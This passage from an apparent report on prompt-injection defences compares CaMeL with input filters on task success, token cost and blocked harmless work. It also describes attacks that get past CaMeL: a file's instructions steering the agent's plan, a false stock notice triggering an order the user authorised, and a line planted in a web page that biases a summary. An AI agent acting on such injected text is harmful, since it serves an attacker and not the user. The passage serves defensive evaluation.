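Restrictions like these make a product less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as maintaining comparable task performance, but it did worse in later tests. In *AutoDojo*, it caused the largest loss of ordinary task success on four of the five models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

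CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median AgentDojo task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested a version for agents that operate a computer. Up to five attempts at each of 17 tasks cost $5.40 in total, or $11.57 with one kind of added consistency check. Cheaper designs may follow, since *CapLite* reports the same task success under attack as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost.

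Filters can also reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In *AgentSys* (2026), an agent protected by ProtectAI's filter completed 40.64% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 59.85% for one that merely marked untrusted text. A buyer should therefore compare CaMeL with a filter at the threshold the product would use, rather than assume the filter never blocks harmless text.

Some tasks don't fit the separation of data and commands. If a user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the file has to influence the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports two successful attacks on CaMeL in this task with policy checks off, because the privileged model had written a plan that carried out whatever the file requested. Untrusted text can also affect which of the steps the user has already authorised the agent takes. If the user tells the agent to order a jacket only if it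 is in stock, a false stock notice can trigger the order.

Other attacks, such as the planted line in the browser example, never involve a tool. The quarantined model has to read the page to summarise it, so it may recommend the shop without breaking any rule about payments or emails. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a user who asks for forbidden content. The browser's maker would still need a filter for these harms and would need to retest it after each update.
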